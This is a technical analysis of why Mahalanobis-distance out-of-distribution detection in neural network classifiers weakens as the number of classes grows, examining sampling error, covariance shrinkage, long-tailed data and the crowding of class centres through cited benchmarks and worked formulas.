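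The version of the score is not an obvious explanation either, since Liu and colleagues and Morteza and Li all took their features from the second-to-last layer. Implementation details do matter, though. The two papers used the same trained networks, and their figures for MSP and the energy score are identical, but their figures for MD differ. Liu and colleagues reported an average FPR95 of 54.04% for MD on CIFAR-100, three points better than Morteza and Li's later figure. On SVHN, they reported 57.52%, compared with Morteza and Li's 43.93%. Settings such as the amount of input perturbation could produce differences of this size. In both papers, MD beat the energy score on the same four test sets and lost on Places365 and LSUN-Crop.

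The most likely remaining cause is the network and its training. Morteza and Li used a 40-layer WideResNet (a ResNet with more channels per layer), and Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-18. The two networks classify CIFAR-100 about equally well, with accuracies of 75.96% and 77.25%, so classification accuracy doesn't explain the difference. An effect of this size is plausible because Müller and Hein found that, with the number of classes fixed at 1,000, MD's FPR95 on NINCO was 58.2% for one network and 31.3% for a similar one.

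### Changing only the number of classes

Comparing different datasets can't isolate the effect of the number of classes. Huang and Li tested this effect most directly, on ImageNet, but only for MSP and their own detector, not for MD. They drew random sets of between 50 and 1,000 classes, took 700 training images from each class, and measured detection on the same four OOD test sets. MSP's average FPR95 rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000.

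MSP uses no class centres, covariance or distances, so having many classes must make detection harder for reasons unrelated to the Mahalanobis score. Only a comparison with other scores on the same network can show that MD has a special weakness, and a poor FPR95 for MD on ImageNet-1K is not enough.

More training data didn't prevent the decline. Huang and Li ran two versions of the experiment, both starting with 50 classes of 700 images. In the first, they kept 700 images per class, so the total grew from 35,000 to 700,000 as they added classes. In the second, they kept the total at 35,000, so the number per class fell to 35. On iNaturalist, MSP's FPR95 rose by 42.34 points in the first version and by 56.74 in the second. Having fewer images per class made detection worse, but most of the rise occurred even with 700 per class. The second version also produced the largest increase in FPR95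 that they describe, from 14.45% to 88.02% on Places.

Their detector that groups related classes lost only 4.76 points on iNaturalist in the first version, so the decline isn't inevitable.

Huang and Li used backbones pretrained on all of ImageNet-1K throughout the paper, and in their main experiments they retrained only the final layer. If they did the same when they varied the number of classes, the features were identical at 50 classes and at 1,000, and the network had seen all 1,000 classes in every case. The experiment would then measure the effect of a larger final layer, and would provide little evidence about how features change when a network has to learn more classes. The same design would work well for testing MD, because adding class centres to fixed features would separate the effect of the centres from the effect of training.

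Morteza and Li varied the number of classes for a close relative of MD, the logarithm of the full Gaussian sum, using simulated features. They generated Gaussian classes with 512 features, placed the OOD points in a separate Gaussian cluster at the same distance from every class centre, and increased the number of classes from 10 to 100. FPR95 rose steadily. Estimation errors and badly shaped classes can't have caused the rise, because the centres and covariance were known exactly and every class was Gaussian with the same spread. The simulation shows that a larger number of classes can worsen detection by itself, but not by how much on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, because real OOD images are not equally far from every class.

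A test in object detection also supports this. *Open-Set Semi-Supervised Object Detection* (2022) compared several OOD scores while varying the number of known classes, and found that some were much more sensitive to that number than others. The most robust score was learned during training rather than computed afterwards from the features.

### Many classes in a food-sorting machine

*ICONIC-444*, a benchmark from January 2026, contains more than 3.1 million photographs of small objects falling through an industrial sorting machine. It has four classification tasks, and the one with the most classes is between ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K in size.

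| Task | Classes | Training images | Images per class, on average | ResNet-18 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almond | 7 | 9,400 | 1,343 | 95.53% |
| Wheat | 12 | 83,200 | 6,933 | 94.72% |
| Kernels | 29 | 365,300 | 12,597 | 96.38% |
| Food-grade | 324 | 291,600 | 900 | 94.31% |

MD beat both MSP and the energy score here on every kind of OOD image, including the near-OOD images, which show other foods. Averaged over the four tasks, two networks and four kinds of OOD image, FPR95 was 32.31% for MD, 62.26% for MSP and 54.42% for the energy score. AUROC was 87.98% for MD, 81.12% for MSP and 75.19% for the energy score. MD did better with the ResNet-18 than with the other network, a small transformer.

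These averages are weak evidence about large numbers of classes, because three of the four tasks have fewer than thirty. MD could average 87.98% AUROC even if it scored only 60% on the 324-class task, as long as it scored about 97% on the other three. Per-task results would be more informative than most existing comparisons, because the camera, lighting and networks are the same throughout and accuracy hardly changes between 7 classes and 324.

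The benchmark's creators attribute the success of feature-based scores to its images, which each show a single object on a plain blue background. They argue that such controlled data gives the features a more regular structure. ImageNet's photographs vary far more within each class. If the creators are right, MD's difficulties on ImageNet come partly from this variation, which would be a problem even with few classes.

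### What else changes with the number of classes

The four benchmarks of Zhang and colleagues differ in much more than their class counts. Each step from one to the next keeps some things constant and changes others:

| Step | Stays the same | Changes besides the number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | Network, training procedure, image size, total training images, far-OOD test sets | Images per class, accuracy, one near-OOD test set |
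| CIFAR-100 to ImageNet-200 | Type of network, length of training | Image size, images per class, accuracy, every OOD test set except Textures |
| ImageNet-200 to ImageNet-1K | Source of the images, OOD test sets | Network, training procedure, accuracy |

The step from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 is the cleanest comparison, and MD's performance drops most there. On the shared far-OOD test sets, its AUROC falls by 20.3 points, while MSP's falls by 13.0. This is the benchmark's best evidence that more classes cause a problem specific to MD. But the number of images per class also drops from 5,000 to 500, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more classes from the effect of fewer images per class.

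From ImageNet-200 to ImageNet-1K, MD no longer loses more than MSP. Its near-OOD AUROC falls by 6.5 points and its far-OOD AUROC by 0.5, whereas MSP loses 7.3 and 4.9. The ResNet-50 may have helped MD more than it helped MSP, so this doesn't prove that five times as many classes are harmless. But it is evidence against any explanation in which MD deteriorates faster than other scores all the way up to a thousand classes.

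The CIFAR and ImageNet benchmarks differ in more than their number of classes. ImageNet images are larger than CIFAR's 32×32 pixels, most of the OOD test sets are different, and "near" and "far" have different meanings. Any of these differences could explain the modest recovery between 100 and 200 classes.

The networks' accuracy could also explain the results. MD's and MSP's near-OOD results on the four benchmarks are both in the same order as the networks' accuracies, with CIFAR-10 first, then ImageNet-200, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. Four benchmarks are too few to establish a connection, and MD's far-OOD results break the pattern, but accuracy fits the near-OOD results better than the number of classes does. A network that confuses its known classes may have poorer features for recognising unknown ones.

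The OOD images also become more similar to the known classes as the number of known classes grows, even if the test set stays the same. A classifier trained on only 200 of ImageNet's classes has fewer classes that resemble the images in SSB-hard. Contamination also grows, because an SSB-hard image that shows one of the other 800 classes is correctly labeled OOD for ImageNet-200 but wrongly labeled OOD for ImageNet-1K. Both effects make a thousand-class test harder for every score.

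The number of images per class matters particularly for MD. *Open-Set Semi-Supervised Object Detection* reports that Euclidean distance, which needs no covariance, worked better than MD for a detector trained on only about 4,000 ID images. The paper's explanation is that a covariance for so many features is hard to estimate from so little data, especially when there are barely more examples than features.

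## Sampling error in the class centres and the shared covariance

The sampling errors in the class centres and the shared covariance can be calculated, and on the balanced benchmarks they are too small to explain why MD fails with many classes. Many people still attribute the failure to having too few training images per class to estimate each centre well, and too many covariance entries to estimate accurately. This sounds plausible for CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10. Sampling error does matter when a detector has only a handful of examples per class, or when some classes are much rarer than others.

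### The error in a class centre

Suppose class c has true centre μ_c and covariance Σ. Averaging N_c independent images divides the covariance by N_c, so the estimated centre μ̂_c varies around μ_c with covariance Σ/N_c. Its expected squared Mahalanobis distance from the true centre is

E[(μ̂_c − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ̂_c − μ_c)] = trace(Σ⁻¹ Σ/N_c) = d/N_c

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Whitened features make this easier to see. Each of the d features then has variance 1, so the centre's expected squared error is 1/N_c in each of d directions. The features don't have to be Gaussian.

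A new ID image is not used to estimate the class centre, so its deviation from μ_c is independent of the centre's error. This error therefore raises the image's expected squared distance from d to d + d/N_c. We can compare the increase with the standard deviation of squared distances, which for Gaussian classes is √(2d) even without this error.

| ID dataset | Features (d) | Images in the class (N_c) | Centre error (d/N_c) | Natural spread (√(2d)) |
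|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 5,000 | 0.1 | 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 | 500 | 1.0 | 32 |
| ImageNet-1K, largest classes | 2,048 | 1,300 | 1.6 | 64 |
| ImageNet-1K, smallest class | 2,048 | 732 | 2.8 | 64 |

The feature counts come from a ResNet-18 for CIFAR and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. For most ImageNet classes, the centre error is about 2.5% of the natural spread. The error equals the spread only when a class has N_c = √(d/2) images, or 32 for 2,048 features and 16 for 512.

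Even this comparison overstates the harm when all classes are the same size. The error adds d/N_c on average to the distance of every image, ID or OOD, and adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Only the random part of the error can change the ranking, because it moves a centre closer to some images and farther from others. For an image at squared distance D², this part has a standard deviation of about 2√(D²/N_c), or 2.5 for a typical ImageNet image.

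MD takes the smallest of a thousand distances, so an OOD image's score could reflect whichever of the thousand errors shortens its distance most. If the image were equally far from all the true centres, this would bring it closer by about 8, which is only an eighth of the natural spread.

### Rare classes get inflated distances

The constant cancels only if it is the same for every class. For example, a network might have 512 features, and its dataset might have 500 images in each common class but only 5 in the rarest. The centre error then adds 1 to squared distances from the centre of a common class and 102 to those from the centre of the rare class. A new image of the rare class will have a squared distance of about 614 instead of 512. A threshold of about 567 would accept 95% of images from the common classes but reject nearly nine in ten from the rare class, unless those images were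 closer to another centre.

A Gaussian model in Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, suggests adding the uncertainty in each centre to the covariance of its class. When the centres are far apart compared with the spread within classes, the total is close to (1 + 1/N_c)Σ. Squared distances then shrink by a factor of 1 + 1/N_c, which brings the rare class's squared distance from 614 back to 512.

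However, the model's full score is based on density, and a wider Gaussian has a lower density near its centre. In this example, the lower density penalises the rare class by 93 units on the same scale, so most of the penalty returns. A detector meant to treat rare and common classes alike should therefore use only the corrected distance.

ImageNet-1K hardly needs the correction. Between its largest and smallest classes, the centre error differs by only 1.2.

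### The error in the covariance

Separate covariance matrices would be singular (impossible to invert) for every ImageNet class, since none has more than 1,300 images for 2,048 features.

The shared covariance matrix is estimated from all N images. Estimating the C centres removes one degree of freedom per class, which leaves n = N − C. For ImageNet-1K, n is 1,280,167, about 625 times the number of features. This is very far from the case that Gavish, Talmon and colleagues (2019) warn about in *Optimal Recovery of Mahalanobis Distance in High Dimension*, where the sample covariance is a poor estimate because the number of samples is close to the number of features.

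The Marchenko–Pastur law, a result about large random matrices, gives the size of the distortion. In perfectly whitened features, the true covariance has every eigenvalue equal to 1. (The eigenvalues are the variances along the principal components.) The eigenvalues of an estimate from n samples spread out between

(1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))²

For ImageNet-1K with 2,048 features, the range is 0.92 to 1.08, so the distortion is at most about 8%. For both CIFAR datasets with 512 features, the range is 0.81 to 1.21.

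The 8% error should have little effect on a new image's distance, even though the natural spread of 64 is only about 3% of the average squared distance of 2,048. The largest distortions occur in directions that depend on the accidents of the training sample, and a new image has no reason to line up with them. For Gaussian features, the error in a new image's distance has two parts. The first multiplies all distances by n/(n − d − 1), which increases them by 0.16% on ImageNet and doesn't affect their ranking. The second is a random error of roughly √(2/(n − d)), or 0.13% on ImageNet. This random error is about 2.6 for a typical ImageNet image, against a spread of 64, and about 3.3 for a CIFAR image, against a spread of 32. Heavy-tailed features would make these errors larger, but on ImageNet the random error would have to be about 25 times larger to match the natural spread.

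Adding classes improves the estimate of the shared covariance, as long as each new class has as many images as the old ones. The table shows this for 512 features and 100 images per class.

| Classes | Images in all | Range of eigenvalues (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.08 to 2.96 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.60 to 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.86 to 1.15 |

If covariance error were the main problem, MD should therefore get better as classes are added in this way.

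### Separate covariances and the case for too little data

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, argue in detail that Mahalanobis distance is estimated from too little data. They note that ResNet-101 has 2,048 final features, while typical datasets have about 1,000 to 5,000 images per class.

In one simulation, a Gaussian was fitted to 5,000 points with 2,000 features and then used to measure the distance to new points from the same distribution. With a perfect fit, the unsquared distance would average about 45, but the detector could recognise OOD points only beyond a distance of 62. With 20,000 training points, this limit fell to 50. These limits agree well with the inflation factor n/(n − d − 1) for the squared distance, which predicts average unsquared distances of about 58 and 47 for new ID points.

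The simulation has only one class, so it describes a detector with a separate covariance for each class. If a thousand such classes shared one covariance, the detector would estimate it from five million points, and new ID points would lie at an average distance of about 45, as they should.

Another of their simulations uses a shared covariance, but for only two classes. With 1,000 points per class and 2,000 features, MD's AUROC was about 50%. Subtracting two centres from 2,000 points leaves 1,998 independent directions, two too few for the shared matrix to be invertible. With 10,000 points per class, MD came close to the local outlier factor, a detector that compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with those of its neighbours. A thousand classes of 1,000 points each would provide plenty of data to estimate a shared covariance for 2,000 features.

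Their tests on real images also separate the two kinds of covariance. They measured how much farther test images lay from their class centre than training images did, using a statistic that grows with the gap. They then tested OOD detection between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using each in turn as the OOD set.

| Distance | Gap, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Gap, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
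| Mahalanobis, separate covariances | 40.1 | 85.91% | 15.0 | 69.42% |
| Mahalanobis, shared covariance | 8.8 | 78.18% | 4.5 | 65.65% |
| Ordinary Euclidean distance | 8.9 | 87.38% | 5.7 | 73.29% |

Sharing the covariance removed most of the gap. The remaining gap was no larger than the one for Euclidean distance, which has no covariance to estimate, so it probably comes from the network fitting its training images more closely than new ones. Yet AUROC for telling the two CIFAR datasets apart fell by 7.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, AUROC rose by 1.8 and 0.5 points. If sampling error had been the main obstacle to telling the CIFAR datasets apart, reducing it this much should have raised AUROC for them too.

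Using a separate covariance for each class seems to hurt detection at ImageNet scale. Linderman and colleagues tested their Gaussian model on a ViT with 768 features and got a near-OOD AUROC of 79.28% with a shared covariance. With a full covariance for each class, the AUROC fell to 70.66%, even though the model pulled each matrix towards the average of all classes. They suspect overfitting. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class, full covariances for each class did slightly better than a shared one, at 90.63% against 89.83%. MD uses a shared covariance, so it avoids this problem.

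### A few examples per class

Sampling error becomes important when the whole training set is small. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as the ID datasets. MD beat ODIN on 12 pairs with all the training data, but on only 3 with a tenth of it. They attributed the decline to the difficulty of estimating the covariance.

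That explanation is at best incomplete, because the networks were also retrained on the smaller datasets, which could have made the features worse. A tenth of CIFAR-100 is 50 images per class. With 512 features, the centre error would be about 10 and the random covariance error about 11, which are no longer negligible but still well below the natural spread of 32.

The researchers also compared MD with a detector they proposed, which averages the squared Euclidean distances to 20 images of each class and needs no covariance. With a tenth of the data, their detector beat MD on 10 of the 16 pairs. But when they used OOD images to tune MD's input perturbation, MD won on 10 of the 16. Tuning the perturbation doesn't improve the covariance estimate, so covariance error can't have been MD's only problem.

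Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, isolated the effect of the covariance estimate by keeping the network fixed. They trained RoBERTa, a language model with 768 features, to sort chatbot requests by intent (what the user wants done), using five examples of each intent in the ROSTD dataset. AUROC rose from 84.98% with a covariance estimated from 60 examples to 98.92% with one estimated from about 30,000, close to the 99.8% of a network trained on the full dataset.

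Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. A covariance matrix estimated from 400 examples of 768 features is singular, so detection can work well even when the matrix has no inverse. But 60 examples cover at most 59 of the 768 directions, and a distance computed with a pseudo-inverse excludes the rest.

The centres in this experiment apparently still came from five examples per intent. If so, AUROC reached nearly 99% even though the expected error of the centres was 154, about four times the natural spread of 39. This fits the calculation for classes of equal size, where most of the centre error is a constant that cancels.

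### Shrinkage

When more data aren't available, shrinkage can make the covariance estimate more stable. It mixes the sample covariance Σ̂ with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

Σ̂_shrink = (1 − α) Σ̂ + α v I

Here v is the average of the eigenvalues of Σ̂, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Shrinkage pulls every eigenvalue towards the average. With α = 0.1, for example, eigenvalues of 0, 1 and 5 become 0.2, 1.1 and 4.7. None of the eigenvalues is now zero, so the matrix has an inverse.

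*Covariance Estimation* (2012) describes this as a trade-off between the sample covariance, which is right on average but unstable when data are scarce, and the identity, which is stable but can be badly wrong. The Ledoit–Wolf method uses the data to choose the α that minimises the mixture's expected squared error.

Talur and colleagues tested shrinkage with α fixed at 0.1 on four sets of intents. The table gives AUROC with the plain sample covariance and with shrinkage.

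| Dataset | Intents | Plain, 5 examples each | Shrinkage, 5 each | Plain, 10 each | Shrinkage, 10 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, merged intents | 3 | 71.39% | 94.94% | 87.23% | 96.48% |
| SNIPS | 5 | 76.63% | 90.23% | 85.27% | 90.68% |
| ROSTD | 12 | 85.13% | 94.39% | 94.44% | 97.37% |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 94.34% | 94.84% | 96.07% | 96.05% |

The Ledoit–Wolf method gave almost the same results as the fixed α. With five examples per intent, the gain from shrinkage fell from 23.6 points for 3 intents to 0.5 for 150. With ten examples for each of the 150 intents, the covariance of the 768 features was estimated from 1,500 examples, and the gain disappeared.

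The datasets differ in other ways, but the same pattern appeared when the researchers varied the number of intents within CLINC150. Shrinkage did far better than the plain covariance with few intents, and their results converged as the number of intents grew. Detection also became harder with more intents, even though the covariance estimate improved, so the added difficulty must have had another cause.

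Pooling more examples removes the advantage of shrinkage because the sample covariance becomes accurate enough to use alone. According to *On the Strong Convergence of the Optimal Linear Shrinkage Estimator* (2013), the Ledoit–Wolf method does best when there are many features per sample or when the eigenvalues are similar, but ImageNet-1K has only 0.0016 features per image.

Researchers still use shrinkage with a shared covariance, for instance in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026). If shrinkage improved MD on a very large dataset, that wouldn't prove that sampling error had been the problem, because shrinkage also changes the score itself. In a direction whose variance is a thousandth of the average, a shrinkage weight α of 0.001 doubles the variance and halves that direction's contribution to the squared distance.

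Another option is to reduce the number of features. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* kept only the principal components that account for 99.5% of the variance, which removed up to 90% of the features. This reduces both kinds of sampling error, but the detector can no longer detect how an OOD image differs from the training data in the discarded directions.

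### Long-tailed datasets

In a long-tailed dataset, a few classes have most of the images and many have very few. Peng, Chen and Gu (2026), in *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, tested separate and pooled covariances on long-tailed versions of CIFAR. They also tried scaling every feature vector to length one, because rare classes tended to have longer feature vectors. These are the AUROCs for a simple classifier trained on long-tailed CIFAR-100:

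| Covariance | Original features | Features scaled to length one |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each class | 50.40% | 71.95% |
| Pooled | 54.81% | 78.35% |

Pooling added 4.4 points with the original features and 6.4 with the scaled ones, while scaling added more than 20 points with or without pooling. With the original features, pooling made detection worse for five of the seven tested networks trained without auxiliary OOD images. With scaled features, it improved detection for all seven, by 3.8 to 9.7 points.

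Part of this gain may come from a small constant added to each eigenvalue of the pooled matrix, which acts much like shrinkage. Better covariance estimates therefore seem to add several points on long-tailed data, but only after a larger problem with feature length is fixed. Neither version corrects for error in the centres of rare classes, so these results don't show how much harm that error does.

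### Balanced datasets

MD's near-OOD AUROC drops by more than 25 points from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, both in the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues and in a later run by Linderman and colleagues. Sampling error in the centres and covariance, the usual explanation, changes too little between the two datasets to account for this drop. With the same total number of images and the same 512 features, the error in the shared covariance is practically the same for both. The centre error rises by less than one unit, against a natural spread of 32.

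On ImageNet-1K, MD reached a near-OOD AUROC of 78.97% with the same researchers' ViT, compared with 75.80% for MSP, so having to estimate a thousand centres didn't prevent MD from working well. Müller and Hein found that MD's performance varied widely between networks, even though all of them had more than a million ImageNet images for estimating the covariance. They attribute the failures to variation in feature length.

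Having fewer images per class could still hurt MD indirectly, because the network would have less data to learn each class from. The features themselves would then be worse, and estimating their centres and covariance more accurately wouldn't fix them.

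## Taking the nearest of a thousand centres

Adding classes makes OOD images harder for MD to detect even when the centres and covariance are exact. MD is the distance to the nearest centre, and every new centre is another chance for an OOD image to lie close to one. The size of this effect depends on how the centres are arranged and how far away the OOD images are. A simple model suggests this effect could explain about 10 of the 25.5 points that MD's near-OOD AUROC loses between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

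### Why extra centres favour OOD images

If a detector gets one more class centre while the network's features stay fixed, an image's distance to its nearest centre either stays the same or falls, because all the old centres are still there. An ID image is usually nearest to the centre of its own class, so a new centre seldom changes its distance. An OOD image has no centre of its own, so a new one is more likely to be closer than the rest. As the number of classes grows, OOD scores fall towards ID scores, while the threshold barely moves.

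ID scores also fall a little. In the ImageNet test by Lee and colleagues, the nearest centre belonged to the wrong class for about a quarter of the images, even with a 101-layer ResNet. The score for each of those images is smaller than the distance to its own class's centre, which lowers the threshold slightly and offsets some of the loss.

Face recognition has the same problem. A system compares a photograph with a gallery of enrolled people and returns the most similar faces. According to the literature review in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), enlarging the gallery raises the similarity scores of wrong matches but hardly changes those of true matches. The review cites one set of tests, with galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people, in which performance fell roughly with the logarithm of the gallery's size, so each doubling lowered it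 by about the same amount.

### How much closer the nearest centre gets

In whitened features, MD is ordinary squared distance. Suppose the class centres are scattered at random in m of the d dimensions, with the same Gaussian spread in each, and an OOD image lies exactly in the middle of them. The other d − m dimensions add the same amount to its squared distance from every centre, so they don't affect which centre is nearest.

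Within the m dimensions, the squared offset from the image to a random centre is proportional to a chi-squared variable with m degrees of freedom, which is the sum of the squares of m independent standard normal numbers. The smallest of C such offsets lies near the 1/(C + 1) quantile. About 9% of offsets fall below this quantile with 10 centres, and about 0.1% with 1,000. The table gives the squared offset to the nearest centre as a fraction of the average squared offset.

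| Dimensions in which the centres vary (m) | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 2,048 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Going from 10 classes to 1,000 halves the offset in 20 dimensions but reduces it by only about 5% in 2,048. A sum of many squares varies little relative to its average, so in high dimensions even the nearest centre is almost as far away as the others.

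This crowding therefore depends on how many dimensions the centres really occupy, which can be far fewer than the number of features. If most of the differences between ImageNet's classes lie along a few dozen directions, a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features could still have crowded centres. Training may also space the centres more evenly than if they were placed at random, leaving fewer unusually close to the middle.

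### Equally spaced centres

The example treats the OOD image as a fixed point. Real OOD images vary, and this variation causes crowding even when all centres are equally far from the average OOD image.

Morteza and Li analyse a model of this kind. Each of the C classes is Gaussian with the identity matrix as its covariance, and so are the OOD images, whose mean is at the origin. Every class centre is a distance α from the origin and √2·α from every other centre, so the centres lie in perpendicular directions. The squared distance from an OOD image x to the centre of class c is

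‖x‖² + α² − 2α g_c

where g_c measures how far x lies in the direction of that centre. The C values of g_c are independent standard normal numbers, and the nearest centre is the one with the largest. On average, the largest is 1.54 with 10 classes, 2.51 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000. The more directions there are, the further an image is likely to lean towards one of them by accident.

Morteza and Li used 512 features and α = 10 in the simulation where they raised the number of classes from 10 to 100. With these settings, the formula gives OOD images an average MD 69 higher than that of ID images when there are 10 classes, but only 50 higher when there are 100. The natural spread of the scores is 32, so MD's FPR95 would rise from about 33% to 56%.

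The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much crowding could lower AUROC on CIFAR. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, MD has a near-OOD AUROC of 84.2% on CIFAR-10, which the formula matches with 10 classes, 512 features and an α of about 8.5. With the same α and 100 classes, the formula predicts about 74%, but the measured result on CIFAR-100 was 58.69%. Crowding would thus account for about 10 points of the drop, not much more than the 7.8 that MSP lost, and leave about 15 unexplained.

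This estimate is crude because it assumes that OOD images are equally far from every centre and that both networks place them at the same distance. But it suggests that something besides crowding, such as a change in the features, contributes to MD's failure on CIFAR-100.

### When the average gap reaches zero

Morteza and Li also prove a result about the number of classes, their Proposition 6. It concerns the sum

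exp[−½ D²(x, μ_1)] + … + exp[−½ D²(x, μ_C)]

which is proportional to the density of ID images at x. They define the gap as the average of this sum over ID images minus its average over OOD images. A larger gap should make the two easier to separate.

Let A(γ) be the average of one class's term over images whose own mean lies a distance γ from that class's centre. An ID image gets A(0) from its own class and A(√2·α) from each of the C − 1 others. An OOD image gets A(α) from all C classes. The gap is therefore

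A(0) − A(α) + (C − 1)[A(√2·α) − A(α)]

Because A(γ) falls as γ grows, the expression in square brackets is negative, and each added class shrinks the gap. The added class's centre is closer to OOD images than to images of the other known classes.

For Gaussian classes, A(γ) = 2^(−d/2) exp(−γ²/4). If q stands for exp(−α²/4), the gap becomes

2^(−d/2) (1 − q)[1 − (C − 1)q]

This reaches zero when C − 1 = 1/q, or

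C = 1 + exp(α²/4)

The gap stays positive only if α is greater than about 3.0 with 10 classes, 4.3 with 100 and 5.3 with 1,000. The required distance grows slowly because it depends on the number of classes only through its logarithm.

A positive gap can be too small for detection to work. With 2,048 features and α = 5.3, OOD images have an average squared offset of 28 from each centre, less than half the natural spread of 64. MD would rank them little better than chance, or worse once it took the nearest of a thousand centres.

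Detection can also get worse while the gap hardly changes. In the simulation with α = 10, going from 10 to 100 classes clearly raises FPR95 but reduces the gap by only about one part in a billion. The gap would not reach zero until there were about 72 billion classes.

The mismatch arises because the gap compares average densities, while AUROC and FPR95 depend on rankings. With 512 features, a typical ID image has a squared distance of about 512 from its own centre. But the density falls so steeply with distance that images with a squared distance of about 256, which practically never occur, dominate its average. Proposition 6 gives the right direction for the effect of adding classes on a detector's performance, but not the size of that effect.

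The model also needs at least as many features as classes, since a space of d dimensions has only d perpendicular directions. A ResNet-50 has enough for ImageNet-1K, but a ViT-B, with 768 features, does not.

### Summing over the classes instead

Morteza and Li call their alternative to MD, the logarithm of the sum over all classes, GEM (Gaussian mixture based energy measurement). On the same scale as MD, with higher values again meaning more likely OOD, the score is

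−2 log{exp[−½ D²(x, μ_1)] + … + exp[−½ D²(x, μ_C)]}

GEM scored almost the same as MD on CIFAR-10, as it did on CIFAR-100. Its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 93.23%, against 93.24% for MD, and their FPR95 differed by at most 0.82 points on any of the six CIFAR-10 test sets.

GEM and MD can't differ by much, because the sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most C times that term. GEM therefore lies between MD − 2 log C and MD. The difference is at most 4.6 for 10 classes, 9.2 for 100 and 13.8 for 1,000, and it reaches that maximum only when all the centres are equally near.

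Usually it is far smaller, because the exponential gives distant centres almost no weight. In the simulated setting with 100 classes, the second-nearest centre is typically about 7 units of squared distance further away than the nearest, so its term is only 3% as large.

Crowding also affects GEM, which uses a sum instead of a minimum. With more classes, ID images occupy more of the feature space, so an OOD image is more likely to fall in an occupied part. GEM got worse in Morteza and Li's simulation even though it measured the density perfectly, so taking a minimum is not the underlying problem.

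The distances to the other centres can still help if a score gives them more weight. *MahaVar* finds that ID images tend to have one centre much closer than all the rest, while the nearest centre stands out less for OOD images. Its detector combines MD with the variance of an image's distances across classes, so an image is scored as more likely to be ID when one centre is much closer than the others.

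On ImageNet, adding the variance to plain MD raised AUROC, averaged over three backbones, from 80.24% to 86.76%. Variance alone reached 59.91%, so the nearest distance is still needed. The thousand centres evidently provide useful information that MD and GEM discard.

### Crowding in real features

Talur and colleagues measured crowding directly by varying the number of chatbot intents in CLINC150 and training RoBERTa on each subset with ten examples per intent. Going from 3 to 20 intents reduced the distance from an OOD request to the nearest centre by 20%. With all 150 intents, the average Euclidean distance between ID and OOD requests was 37% lower.

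The researchers blame this crowding for the decline in detection as the number of intents grew. The 20% fall is what we would expect if the argument is right. In the example with randomly scattered centres, a fall of that size would occur if the centres varied in about 14 dimensions, although RoBERTa has 768 features.

But Talur and colleagues trained a new model for each subset, so the features changed along with the number of centres. The 37% figure suggests such a change. Adding centres to fixed features can only reduce the distance to the nearest one, and there is no reason it would reduce the average distance so much. Training on more intents may have moved all the features closer together. If ID requests also moved closer to their own centres, some of the fall in distance would not hurt detection.

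Crowding did not make MD worse than the softmax baseline, MSP. With all 150 intents and ten examples each, MD's AUROC was still 0.8 points higher.

Kaymak, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning After Model Deployment*, avoided retraining by freezing both the shared covariance and the network that supplied the features, DINOv2, a ViT trained without labels. Their system started with half the classes of a dataset, and images from the other half arrived in a stream. Each time the system flagged an image as OOD, it received the true label and updated that class's centre. A new class counted as known after 30 updates.

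The F-score for OOD detection combines the share of flagged images that are really OOD with the share of OOD images that the detector flags. MD using only the centres of known classes had an F-score of 75.20% on CIFAR-10, 73.88% on CIFAR-100 and 76.86% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

So with good fixed features, MD can work about as well with up to 200 centres as with up to 10. But this compares different datasets, whose unknown classes may not be equally hard to detect. F-score also depends on how many images in the stream are OOD, which changes as the system learns new classes. A cleaner test would add centres within one dataset and measure AUROC on the same OOD images each time.

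### Why near-OOD images suffer most

An OOD image that starts far from every centre can move much closer to one and still be easy to detect. Suppose a network has 2,048 features and its class centres vary in 20 dimensions. If the classes are Gaussian, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images lies about 106 above their average squared distance. The table shows how far above that average an OOD image would score, ignoring its own random variation.

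| Average squared offset from the centres | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 122 | 59 |
| 2,000 | 1,220 | 590 |

The offset halves in both rows, but only the nearer image falls below the threshold.

In the model with equally spaced centres, distant images are even less likely to be missed. Crowding subtracts an amount proportional to α from the squared offset, which grows as α². With 1,000 classes, crowding removes about 65% of the squared offset when α is 10, but only about 16% when α is 40. In Morteza and Li's simulations, the difference between 10 and 100 classes likewise nearly disappeared when the OOD images were very far away.

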